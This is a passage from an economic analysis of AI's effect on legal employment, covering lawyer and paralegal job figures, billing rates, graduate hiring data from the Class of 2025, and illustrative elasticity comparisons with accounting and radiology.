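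These totals make it unlikely that AI was already cutting hours quickly. If AI had been raising output per worker by 12.6% a year, as in the three-year case, demand would have had to grow by nearly 15% for employment to rise by 1.8%. But the totals can't rule out a small effect. If AI raised output per worker by 2% over the year, demand grew by about 3.8%, and employment would have grown faster without AI.

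They also combine lawyers with everyone else who works in legal services. LawFuel reports that after five years of almost no growth, the number of US lawyers rose by 18,757 between 2024 and 2025, partly because of an unusually large graduating class. Bloomberg Law's *Employment Data Show Mixed Picture on Law Occupations* (2025) reports that unemployment among lawyers and other legal professionals also rose, from 1.1% in late 2024 to a still very low 1.6% in the second quarter of 2025.

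The signs are less clear for paralegals. FindLaw noted in the spring of 2026 that many new legal jobs were for paralegals, legal secretaries and similar staff, but thought total legal employment could keep rising even if firms moved away from traditional support roles. At a conference in Sacramento in May, support staff said AI was changing their jobs rather than replacing them, and reported more demand for experienced people who understand the technology, according to Daily Journal's *AI reshapes legal support work, but paralegals see opportunity* (2026). People who had already lost their jobs were probably less likely to attend.

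Lawyers' recorded hours haven't fallen either, at least at firms that use Clio's software, where Clio projects slightly more billable time in 2026 than in 2025. Since 2023, hourly rates have risen by 33% for associates, or 10% a year, and by 29% for partners. So far, firms seem to have kept much of the benefit of any time AI has saved them and passed little of it on to clients through hourly rates. Bills for whole matters could still have fallen if firms worked fewer hours on each.

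The job cuts that law firms have publicly linked to AI have mostly affected support staff. Clifford Chance confirmed in November 2025 that it planned to cut about a tenth of its business services jobs in London, and Baker McKenzie announced in February 2026 that it would cut several hundred such jobs worldwide. Both gave AI as one of several reasons. Employers may prefer to blame cuts on new technology rather than on weak finances or cheaper staff abroad, so these announcements probably overstate AI's role.

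Across the economy, the losses are also concentrated in support roles. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025 in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI, while total employment rose 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs.

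### Junior and senior jobs

The invoices Remus and Levy studied show that lawyers' tasks are about equally easy to automate at every rank. But junior jobs are more at risk, because a firm can shrink by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

Suppose a firm has 100 lawyers, and each year ten leave and ten graduates replace them. To shrink by 2% a year, as in the ten-year case with a weak response to price, it hires eight graduates. To shrink by 4.4% a year it hires five or six, and to shrink by 7.5% it hires two or three. A modest fall in employment can therefore mean a sharp fall in graduate hiring, with little effect on senior lawyers. Only the most extreme case in the table, a fall of 10.8% a year, would force the firm to dismiss people.

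The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects around 39,300 paralegal openings a year, or 10% of all paralegal jobs, mostly to replace people who change occupation or retire. If employers cut paralegal jobs by 5% a year, openings would roughly halve.

Graduate hiring should therefore be one of the first places to look for an effect of AI. Mehta reports figures from the National Association for Law Placement for the Class of 2025:

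| | Class of 2025 | Change from Class of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 36,206 | −7.0% |
| Graduates with jobs | 32,619 | −7.7% |
| Jobs at firms with over 500 lawyers | 6,588 | −7.5% |

The fall at the largest firms was the first since the Class of 2014, but it is weak evidence of an effect from AI because the class was also 7.0% smaller. About 18.2% of its members got a job at one of these firms, compared with 18.3% of the previous class. A record 84.6% of graduates found jobs that required or anticipated admission to the bar.

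The figures also provide little evidence about the effects of 2026's AI. Large firms usually recruit students about two years before they start work, so most of these offers date from 2023. If the newest models are changing firms' plans, the effect will appear mainly in the classes of 2027 and 2028.

Experienced lawyers seem to be in demand. Mehta reports that the 141 US and Canadian firms in one survey hired 3,296 associates from other employers in 2025 and 3,039 straight from law school. One possible reason is that someone has to check AI's work and clients prefer to pay for people with experience. But hiring from a competitor also saves the cost of training, with or without AI, and one year's figures don't show whether the balance has changed.

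The pressure on fees is a more direct threat to junior jobs. Large firms make much of their profit by billing clients far more for junior lawyers' research and document review than those lawyers cost. If banks stop paying for these hours, firms lose a reason to hire graduates, even for work that AI can't yet do well. Partners bring in clients and share in the profits, so their jobs are much safer. They will also need successors, which gives firms some reason to keep training people whose work doesn't cover its cost.

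Employment counts could understate or overstate this. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as lawyers* point out that the measured number of employed lawyers could fall if lawyers move to solo practice. If AI makes it easier for a lawyer to leave a firm and work alone, a count based on employers' payrolls would record that as a lost job.

### Accounting and radiology

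The same 30% cut in hours over five years would affect other professions differently, because their demand grows for different reasons. The elasticities and growth rates in this table are again only illustrations.

| Profession | Elasticity η | Other growth a year | Employment after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.3 | 0.5% | −20% |
| Accounting (tax returns and audits) | 0.1 | 0.5% | −26% |
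| Radiology | 0 | 4% | −15% |

Accountants do a lot of work that the law requires a fixed number of times. A company files one annual tax return however little it costs, and there is usually no opponent using AI to add to the work. Cheaper accounting therefore creates less new work than cheaper litigation might. Demand for tax advice is less fixed, and accountants who move into it could keep their jobs.

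Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which software takes over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and leaves them with unusual cases and client questions. Fewer people can do the remaining work, so wages may rise while employment falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support jobs, which include bookkeeping clerks, to fall 4.0% by 2035.

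In radiology, patients rarely pay the full price of a scan and another doctor usually orders it, so cheaper reading may not lead directly to more scans. But an ageing population needs more scans anyway. If radiologists' hours fell by 33% over five years, as Langlotz forecasts, the workload would have to grow by 8.3% a year to keep employment unchanged. If radiologists saved only 15%, because they spend so much of the day on work other than reading images, growth of 4% a year would raise employment by about 3% over the same period.
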